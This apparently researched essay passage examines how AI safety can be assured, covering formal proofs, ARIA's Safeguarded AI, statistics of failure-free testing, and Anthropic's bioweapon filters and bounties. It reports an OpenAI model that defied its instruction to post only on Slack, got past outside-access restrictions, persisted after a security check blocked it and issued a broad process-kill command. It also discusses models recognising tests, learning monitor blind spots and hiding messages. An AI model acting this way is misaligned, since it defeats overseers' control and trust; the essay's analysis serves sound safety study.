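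Hatfield-Dodds also dismisses the idea that world models of this kind will be both true and useful. Researchers can easily make a model true by allowing for more possibilities, but if it allows for too many, they can't use it to prove anything. If the tank model allowed the town to use up to 10 cm a minute, it would cover the burst water main. But a pump that adds 4 cm a minute could not keep up, so no controller would meet the specification. Researchers probably have to work out separately for each application whether they can find a model between these extremes.

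He considers monitoring an excellent idea, but thinks it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims a proof makes harm physically impossible, but it is less persuasive against a conditional guarantee, because the monitor checks whether the conditions still hold.

He also objected that AI restricted to answering formal questions would be unstable and uncompetitive, because somebody could turn it into an agent and companies could earn more from agents that act freely. Omohundro replied that people don't need AI systems with their own goals, since a system that returns solutions with proofs could solve the same problems. He acknowledged that small models running on phones may become powerful enough to cause harm, and that regulating large data centres would not prevent this. He proposed putting proof checks around the infrastructure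 that such models might attack.

Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. One defender answered that the main paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test the proposal.

### Proofs about neural networks

Both sides agree that large models are hard to analyse directly. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a large model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are too complicated to reason about. Ammann largely accepts this, and Omohundro doubts that current methods will be practical for the kind of network behind today's chatbots. The proposal therefore puts a gatekeeper around the AI system instead of trying to prove that the system itself is safe.

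Researchers can prove some properties of simpler networks. A typical result is that if the inputs stay within one range, the output will stay within another. This can be useful for a network that controls a motor, but there is no obvious way to express "never gives harmful advice" as a range of numbers.

A tiny invented network shows why such proofs become difficult. It takes a number x between 0 and 1. Two artificial neurons each pass x on unchanged, and a third subtracts one result from the other, so the output is always 0. The simplest verification method calculates only the range of each neuron's output. Both numbers being subtracted lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives a range of −1 to 1 for the result. This is correct but much too loose, because the ranges don't show that the two numbers are always equal. More careful methods track such relationships, but they need more computation,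 and a large network has an enormous number of relationships to track.

Another approach is to replace the neural network with ordinary code that can be proved correct. Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers, then used an automated method to turn what it had learned into code. They proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen. Tegmark called this a toy example. He and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, so their plan depends on this kind of conversion working for far more complicated skills.

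### ARIA's change of direction

Safeguarded AI is the largest test of these ideas in the sources discussed here. It is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. As of April 2025, nine teams were to develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

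Later that year ARIA dropped a major part of the plan, which was to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

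ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA attributes this decision to rapid progress in AI, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser.

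The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The original plan relied on political and commercial conditions that ARIA no longer expects, so the change of plan isn't evidence that the mathematics failed. A gatekeeper can restrict only the AI systems that run behind it, so it offers no direct protection against a powerful model run elsewhere. Under the new plan, ARIA aims to make the likely targets of such a model harder to attack. Hatfield-Dodds thought better software security would be very valuable, but he didn't regard it as an AI safety agenda in its own right.

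### Proofs written by AI

The case for verifying software has become stronger because AI now writes so much of it. Ammann argues that AI agents produce code faster than people can check it. Proofs used to take too much work to close this gap. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) puts the work of verifying seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

AI could reduce that cost considerably. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which general-purpose models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. She also reports that in early 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. The team proved that compressing a file and decompressing it always returns the original data.

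These results weaken Dickson's prediction that AI would be a major help only with superintelligence, if at all. But he had already expected AI to become good at finding proofs, and thought models and specifications would be the harder problems. The zlib result shows why specifications still matter. A program that left every file unchanged would also return the original data, so this property alone doesn't show that the program compresses anything.

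Ammann agrees that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". AI can suggest specifications and look for cases they miss, but a person still has to decide whether they describe the right thing. If the same AI system writes the code, the proof and the specification, the checker can confirm only that the three are consistent.

For some physical systems, ARIA hopes to use neural certificates. These work roughly like a map that gives every possible situation a height. If the system starts in a valley, can never move uphill, and would have to climb to reach danger, it will never reach danger. A small neural network can learn such a map for a power grid, and a separate checker can test whether these conditions hold. This makes a proof easier to find, but the proof still depends on the model of the grid.

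### Which harms a proof could cover

A guarantee of this kind would hold only if the world model included every effect that matters and the specification described the harm people want to avoid. The checker and hardware would also have to work, and the machine in use would have to be the one the proof describes. The gatekeeper would have to be the AI system's only way of acting on the world.

| Harm | Could a proof cover it? |
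|---|---|
| An intruder exploits a programming error in a power company's software | Yes, for the types of error in the specification, but not if an employee hands over a password |
| An AI controller lets a tank overflow or overloads a grid | Yes, within the conditions the model allows for |
| A DNA synthesiser makes a sequence that is not on an approved list | Yes, if nobody tampers with the machine, but the list itself may contain mistakes |
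| A newly designed virus turns out to be dangerous to people | Not with current biological models |
| A chatbot deceives or manipulates a user | No, because nobody has a usable specification |
| A criminal runs a powerful model on an unrestricted computer | No, although proofs could protect some of the targets |

The proposal partly covers loss of control. For example, a gatekeeper could let an untrusted AI system propose schedules for a power grid and reject any schedule that lacks a proof of safety. The system might still try to hide a message in its choice among safe schedules. Ammann therefore suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the system can only give that answer or decline. This would make the system much safer to use for such problems, but the guarantee would end once its owner connected the system to a chat window.

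## What failure-free testing can show

No chatbot has been proven never to give harmful advice, so developers mostly rely on testing. A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that finds some, because the system may be safe or the test may have been too short to catch a rare failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance that it gets through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, so a clean result is very unlikely if p is large. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

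(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests with no failure, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. For 99% confidence it rises to 4.6/n, and a single failure during the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n. The rule also works when n counts hours or miles, as long as the failure rate is constant.

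The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower or even zero. The 95% means that if the true rate is above the bound, a test of this length will produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has the best-known target for very rare failures, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this target reasonable. With 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, a critical system that just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

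By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 342,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would need 342 years. The target as Littlewood and Strigini quote it excludes software faults. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software where engineers quantify every other risk.

At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached the same result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two ways around it. One is to repair each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment they cite, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000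 years. Each fault takes longer to find because testing finds the ones that cause frequent failures first.

The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they saw far more joint failures than independence would predict. Feasible testing can't rule out such failures. If the two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and engineers who assumed independence would believe their system was a thousand times safer than it was. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of several AI safeguards can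 make the same mistake.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident an observer should be after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is one half. After a thousand clean hours, the observer should give the system an even chance of lasting another thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Greater confidence would have to rest on good reasons the observer had before the test.

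A development method's track record is weaker evidence for the next system's reliability than it seems. If all ten systems built with a method have been sufficiently reliable, the chance that the next one will be too is 11 in 12 under Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Some products are extremely reliable. Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learn that a product is this reliable from years of operating many copies, which is too late for deciding whether to start using it.

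Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept lower reliability requirements or give up measuring by experiment whether a system meets them, and they found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software, even by combining tests with proofs and other evidence. All four researchers accepted that testing works for more modest targets.

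### The driverless-car evidence

Driverless cars have a lower standard to meet, that of the human driver. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars, driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

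Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, has since covered nearly the distance in the RAND calculation, mostly after opening its service to the public.

Waymo's latest results, announced on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June. Waymo compares its cars with people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where it drives most. It uses police records to estimate how many crashes those drivers would have had over the same distance, and it counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

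The counts in the table follow from Waymo's published reductions. The confidence intervals follow from the counts, treating the human figures as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
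| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Death | No separate figure | No separate figure | Too few miles to judge | None |

Waymo calls the data "unequivocal". That is fair for injuries, where the reduction is far larger than the statistical uncertainty, but it would not be fair for deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in deaths. The 275 million miles in the RAND calculation would be enough only if nobody died, and Waymo's totals don't show whether anybody did. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman gives a similar figure of about 300 million miles without a death, and adds that Waymo's cars are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. A fair comparison might therefore need a stricter standard.

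The results for single cities show that a clean record over a short distance can be weak evidence of safety. Around Atlanta, Waymo had no crash with a serious injury in 8.6 million miles, which it reports as a 100% reduction. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate there of 0.22. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so the clean record is compatible with no improvement. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without such a crash imply a reduction of at least about 70%.

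The comparison is also limited because its human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, as nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. Analysts noted of an earlier data release that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Some of the biases probably make Waymo look worse, since people fail to report many crashes and Waymo corrects for this only in its figure for all injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles and passed peer review. Overall, the evidence for a large reduction in injuries is strong, at least in the places where Waymo has driven.

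### Ten thousand clean answers

Suppose a developer gives a language model 10,000 test prompts and finds no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times a day, the result is compatible with an average of up to 300 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 3 million tests without a failure.

Testing time is less of an obstacle for language models than it was for aircraft. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing could in theory show, in a feasible time, that a system meets an extreme reliability target if the system seldom receives an input in use and engineers can test it very quickly. A developer can also test thousands of copies of a language model at once.

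The harder part is checking the answers. If the judge, whether a person or another model, misses half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000. The prompts must also be independent. A set of 10,000 made by rewording 100 originals may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would raise the bound to about 3%.

### Assumptions that fail for frontier models

In a 2025 mailing-list discussion that Derek Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini said he thought the conclusion of the RAND calculation was right, assuming "invariance in a system and the way it is used". For frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, it is unrealistic to assume that either the system or its use will stay the same.

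Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a reliability figure applies only to a particular environment. The same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to convert a figure from one site to the other. The problem is worse for language models, because people keep finding new uses for them and companies keep connecting them to new tools. Test prompts that a developer draws from past conversations may therefore not resemble future use, even a month later.

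Updates cause a separate problem because a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. Strictly, each new version therefore starts again at n = 0. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix other than running the repaired program for a long time. In practice, some of the evidence about an old version carries over to a similar new one, but they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions for most of its results, which gives it enough data for a comparison but can't show whether the newest version is better or worse than the average. It approves each new version through a separate review.

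A more basic difficulty is that some models can recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and already behave differently as a result. Such a model isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone, since it may have learned in training to be especially careful with prompts that look like tests.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testing measures only how it behaves in tests, and running more tests only makes that measurement more precise. Suppose the model recognises 9,500 of the 10,000 prompts as tests and treats the other 500 like ordinary use. Only those 500 are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.6%. At a million prompts a day, that is up to 6,000 failures instead of 300. If the model recognises every prompt as a test, a failure-free result gives no bound for ordinary use. The developer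 usually doesn't know how many prompts the model recognised. Tests based on records of real use should be harder to recognise, but a developer can't collect those records until people are using the model.

Short tests also give a weaker bound on the chance of failure in longer tasks. If the chance of failure is the same in every hour of work, 10,000 one-hour tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3% for a 100-hour task. If the chance rises as the task goes on, the risk could be much higher, and one-hour tests would not reveal the increase.

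### OpenAI's long-running model

Tests designed for shorter tasks can miss failures that appear in longer ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI put the model into limited, monitored use inside the company and saw failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

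In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The task came from a public competition whose rules asked for a public submission, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then submitted its work to a public website. In another task, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and kept trying after a security check blocked it.

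OpenAI attributes such failures to persistence. A model that works for days has many more opportunities to find a way around an obstacle, and each step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long sessions, which suggests that the chance of failure rises with the length of a task.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep following its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that tracks an entire task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine it was using,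 but it did no damage because it timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. An outsider can't turn this clean record into a bound without knowing how many tasks the model did in that time and how long they were. The replays are also limited evidence, because they covered only a small set of situations, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model might not repeat its earlier behaviour in them.

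### What staged release adds

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should combine testing with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause. This approach addresses several of the problems with testing well. Tasks in a limited release are real, so they are as long and varied as those in general use, and a model that behaves well only in tests is more likely to be caught. Limiting access also keeps the number of early failures small. Waymo used the same approach, collecting most of its evidence on ordinary trips.

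Suppose a model has done n real tasks without a failure, and its developer now allows another n. The rule of three gives a bound of 3/n on the failure rate per task, so the new stage will have at most about three failures on average, however large n is. A developer that doubles the use of its model at each stage can therefore expect only a few failures before it has a chance to notice them and make repairs. Staged release is a reasonable way to learn when people can repair the harm.

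A failure-free record is not enough if the first failure would be irreversible. To keep the bound on the average number of failures in the next stage to 1 in 100, that stage could be only 1/300 as long as the failure-free record before it. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would allow a longer stage, but still only about 1/100 as long as that record. Companies don't expand successful products that slowly, and the first stage would have no earlier record to rely on.

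Developers can partly overcome this limit by watching for lesser failures that might come before a disaster. OpenAI's monitor is meant to catch a model while it is still trying to get past a restriction. Such attempts are more common than catastrophes, so they provide evidence sooner. But estimating the risk of a catastrophe from the number of minor incidents requires assuming how the two are related, and Butler and Finelli's example of the joint failures shows how badly such an assumption can mislead. OpenAI also warns that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of the system that approves its actions, in which case a lack of alerts from the monitor would be weak evidence of safety.

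Pausing a model does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's public submission, but other competitors had already seen the method in it, and several later record-setting entries credited it. The method was a harmless way to train small language models faster, but the withdrawal would have come just as late if the submission had contained instructions for a weapon.

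## Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons

Once a model has given someone instructions for a biological weapon, its developer cannot take them back. Since May 2025, Anthropic has therefore run filters on its most capable models to block such answers before they reach the user. It has never claimed that the filters stop every attempt, but for eleven months it wrongly assumed that they were running wherever they were needed.

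Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes the trial results behind the decision to use filters. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. Every participant still made critical mistakes. Anthropic could not tell how much a model like this would help a real attacker over months of work, but it was no longer confident that the help would be too small to matter.

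### The safeguards in February 2026

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into categories. They check requests and answers during the conversation and block information that an attacker would need. The other safeguards mostly serve to find and fix weaknesses in the classifiers and to control who may use a model without them.

| Safeguard | How it works | Position in February 2026 |
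|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Block dangerous material during the conversation | In use on the most capable models, but not on weaker ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Offline monitoring | More powerful classifiers search for signs of misuse without having to keep up with the conversation | Low priority |
| Access controls | Anthropic vets users whose work requires unfiltered answers and exempts them | Up to 10,000 exemptions at one life sciences company and a few hundred users elsewhere, plus a separate service for people with US security clearances |
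| Bug bounty | Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new way past the classifiers | More than 100 active hackers a month on average |
| Threat intelligence | Contractors search public and hidden websites for such methods and for leaked access keys | In use |
| Security | Controls make it harder to steal the model itself | Not expected to stop sophisticated insiders or attackers with a government behind them |

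In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic listed classifiers for offline monitoring among its defences. By February it had "de-emphasized" them because it hadn't found their results actionable enough to make them a priority.

### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic concluded in February that its models' contribution to the risk of a catastrophe from known chemical or biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". The argument depends on how long such a weapon takes to make, and Anthropic expects that someone without expert knowledge would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards for nearly any question on the subject. A method that works only briefly, or makes the answers much worse, would be of little use for such a long project.

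Anthropic acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong, because an attacker might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. The company thought this less likely, and said it would have less confidence in its safeguards if short conversations turned out to be enough.

The evidence that the classifiers worked was mostly an absence of known failures. Since May 2025, Anthropic had not learned of any universal jailbreak findable through an ordinary internet search. Its contractors had found none in private forums either, though Anthropic noted that they might not have gained access to the right ones. Bounty hunters and other outside testers did find jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, more slowly than it had hoped, and its limited testing suggested that most of the jailbreaks made the model's answers worse.

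This record was better than the company had planned for. In its 2025 analysis, Anthropic allowed for a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on as many as 10 to 20 percent of days. It was therefore claiming that the filters would greatly reduce the risk, even though they would sometimes fail.

Anthropic's claim that the risk was "very low" would have been incomplete as a guarantee, because Anthropic gave neither a number nor a time period. The harm and the main assumptions were clearer. The setting also looked clear, because Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's to check that the filters blocked the same content on all three. But these tests could not reveal a problem on a platform that nobody had thought to include.

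### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic disclosed such a problem in its next risk report, on 14 August 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025, when the classifiers were introduced, until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers, which helps the company with training.

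About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Outside vendors had vetted them, but according to Anthropic, many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even an attacker with few resources.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no warning. Anthropic had to go back to the transcripts to find out what had happened.

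Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

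This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would miss. The red-teaming transcripts are also hard to judge, because red-teamers are supposed to make harmful requests, and a real attacker's requests would look much the same. By the rule of three, finding no problems in 30 transcripts is compatible with problems in up to about 10% of the 378.

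Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company reasoned that an attacker would need sustained help over weeks, as it had argued in February. But short conversations don't rule out sustained help, because a person can have many of them, and the figures average about 2,660 exchanges per person. The search of the transcripts is therefore better evidence than the length of the conversations.

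A second failure involved the same contractors. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few of them had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which they could use without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

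Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". It explained that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also became less confident about its other safeguards, and wrote of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The higher rating is consistent with a review that found no misuse, because a failed safeguard creates risk even if no harm follows. Finding one failure is also a reason to check the other safeguards.

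The February report shows that a company can easily miss such a gap. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it would treat any period when its classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was circulating. It expected such outages to be rare, but by then the classifiers had been missing from the human-feedback platforms for about nine months.

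*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside observer's post on the AI Lab Watch blog from about August 2025, had already called Anthropic's published evidence decent, though not a full safety case. It said that some companies' safeguards against misuse seemed adequate "if enabled", but that it was unclear whether the companies had them running all the time.

### Three layers and one switch

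Companies often defend their safeguards by pointing out that there are several of them. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attempts. If their failures are independent, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that all three are absent together, perhaps because one setting controls them or because somebody forgot about a platform. Every attempt succeeds in that case, so the overall chance is

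0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099

or about 1.1%. That is eleven times more than before, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the 1% chance that nothing is running.

Once most of the risk comes from a failure the safeguards share, improving them individually barely reduces it. The table shows how several changes would affect the 1.1% figure.

| Change | Chance that an attempt gets through |
|---|---|
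| None | 1.1% |
| Each safeguard misses 1% instead of 10% | 1.0% |
| A fourth safeguard, which the same setting can turn off | 1.0% |
| Half the chance that all three are absent | 0.6% |
| A fourth safeguard that works even when the other three are absent | 0.11% |

The fourth safeguard misses 10% of attempts whether or not it depends on the same setting as the others. It cuts the risk by nine-tenths if it doesn't depend on that setting, but barely reduces it if it does.

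These numbers are invented, but the same thing went wrong on the human-feedback platforms, where blocking and logging failed together because one setting turned off both. A log that no product setting could turn off would have been a separate layer, since a reviewer reading it might have caught what the filter let through. Where Claude's training to refuse harmful requests still applied, it was a poor substitute, because Anthropic itself says that widely known jailbreaks can defeat such refusals in most current models.

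The 1% wouldn't matter to an attacker who already knew about the unprotected route. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) writes that if somebody claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a place where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a jailbreak.

### What an attack can prove

Computer security has a general version of this problem. In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that observation can never show a system to be secure. One successful attack proves a system insecure, but proving it secure by observation would require seeing every possible attack fail, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

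Herley also concluded that nobody can refute a claim that a particular safeguard is necessary. Refuting it would require finding a system that is secure without the safeguard, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Lists of recommended safeguards therefore grow, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. People also have no systematic way to decide which safeguards matter most.

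A mathematical proof could avoid the first difficulty, but nobody has a usable specification of "dangerous help with biology", so Anthropic has to rely on people trying to break its filters. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it requires a random sample, and nobody can draw one from all the attacks people might think of.

Herley's argument applies to the claim that a system is secure. Red-teaming and bounties can still support more modest claims, such as how long it took a particular group of people to break in.

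Anthropic's bounty programme has produced several successful attacks, which are the clearest kind of result, so the classifiers were insecure in Herley's sense before anyone knew about the human-feedback platforms. This doesn't contradict the February report, in which Anthropic claimed only that highly effective public jailbreaks were rare.

An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence. It suggests that nobody willing to disclose a universal jailbreak for $45,000 has found one. That group probably includes most hobbyists and professional hackers, but not terrorists. Anthropic accepts that the bounty would lose much of its value if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, and its contractors look for black markets for them.

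Hours of red-teaming roughly measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak. If skilled testers need 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak, an attacker with similar skills should expect to need about as long. A more skilled attacker might need much less time, and someone who gets the method from a friend needs none. The figure can also go out of date whenever Anthropic changes the classifiers, which it does repeatedly, so it usually runs a dedicated bounty before a significant change.

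All this evidence is about the system the hackers were given. Anthropic gives them a special version of the model behind the classifiers and pays them to get past them. They could have worked on it for years without learning that another platform had no classifiers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. thezvi inferred from the August report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and he doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what a skilled attacker could do. If he is right, the results from the bounty's hackers, who numbered more than a hundred a month, were a poor guide to what the most capable attackers could do.

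### The value of filters that sometimes fail

Anthropic and others can defend such filters without guaranteeing that they will prevent every attack, because a pandemic is so costly that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. One estimate that Anthropic cites puts the total harm of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. If a set of safeguards lowered the yearly chance of an equally damaging attack from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would be worth about $16 billion a year to the United States alone.

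Detection can also work better than its success rate suggests, because a weapon takes so many steps. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers, and each request has a 5% chance of alerting somebody who then intervenes. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching the attacker at some point is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

If each request had only a 1% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting the attacker at least once would still be about 39%. The same formula shows why rare failures become likely over many attempts, but here repetition works against the attacker. The calculation overestimates the chance of detection if the attacker's method hides every request equally well. If nobody records the alerts, the chance is zero however many requests there are.

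Other obstacles exist regardless of how accurately the classifiers assess any single request. Someone who buys a jailbreak on the black market must trust a criminal seller and risks attracting investigators' attention. The seller must also give up the bounty and keep the method from everyone who might report it. Anthropic considers this combination unlikely. A determined group could still manage it, but the added cost and risk should deter some people who would otherwise try.

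There is some evidence that detection catches people in practice. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, including possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons research. The company said it had blocked every malicious activity it identified and had shared information with governments and other developers (Associated Press, 2026). However, the report can't show how many attempts Anthropic missed.

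Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes the company as saying that sophisticated attackers know AI developers are watching for them. They take advantage of the fact that much of biology has both peaceful and military uses, which gives them "plausible deniability". This suggests that monitoring makes attackers' work harder, because they have to disguise what they are doing. The disguise also makes the remaining attempts harder to recognise, so a developer can't assume that fewer alerts mean fewer attackers.

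*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that misuse through a company's own service is a relatively small problem, because developers largely know how to prevent it and, in the worst case, can stop offering the model widely. It also notes that a company only has to prevent its model from adding to the help that attackers can already get elsewhere. That makes the company's task easier but also limits what its filters can achieve. If Claude refuses to help, an attacker can try a model with weaker safeguards, or download one and remove its safeguards.

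## Open-weight models and the release of gpt-oss

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Most of the capable open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, now come from China, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss of control as permanent. The published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency,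 points out that undoing it takes far less money and skill than training a new model, and that outsiders may never learn of it unless somebody uploads the altered version.

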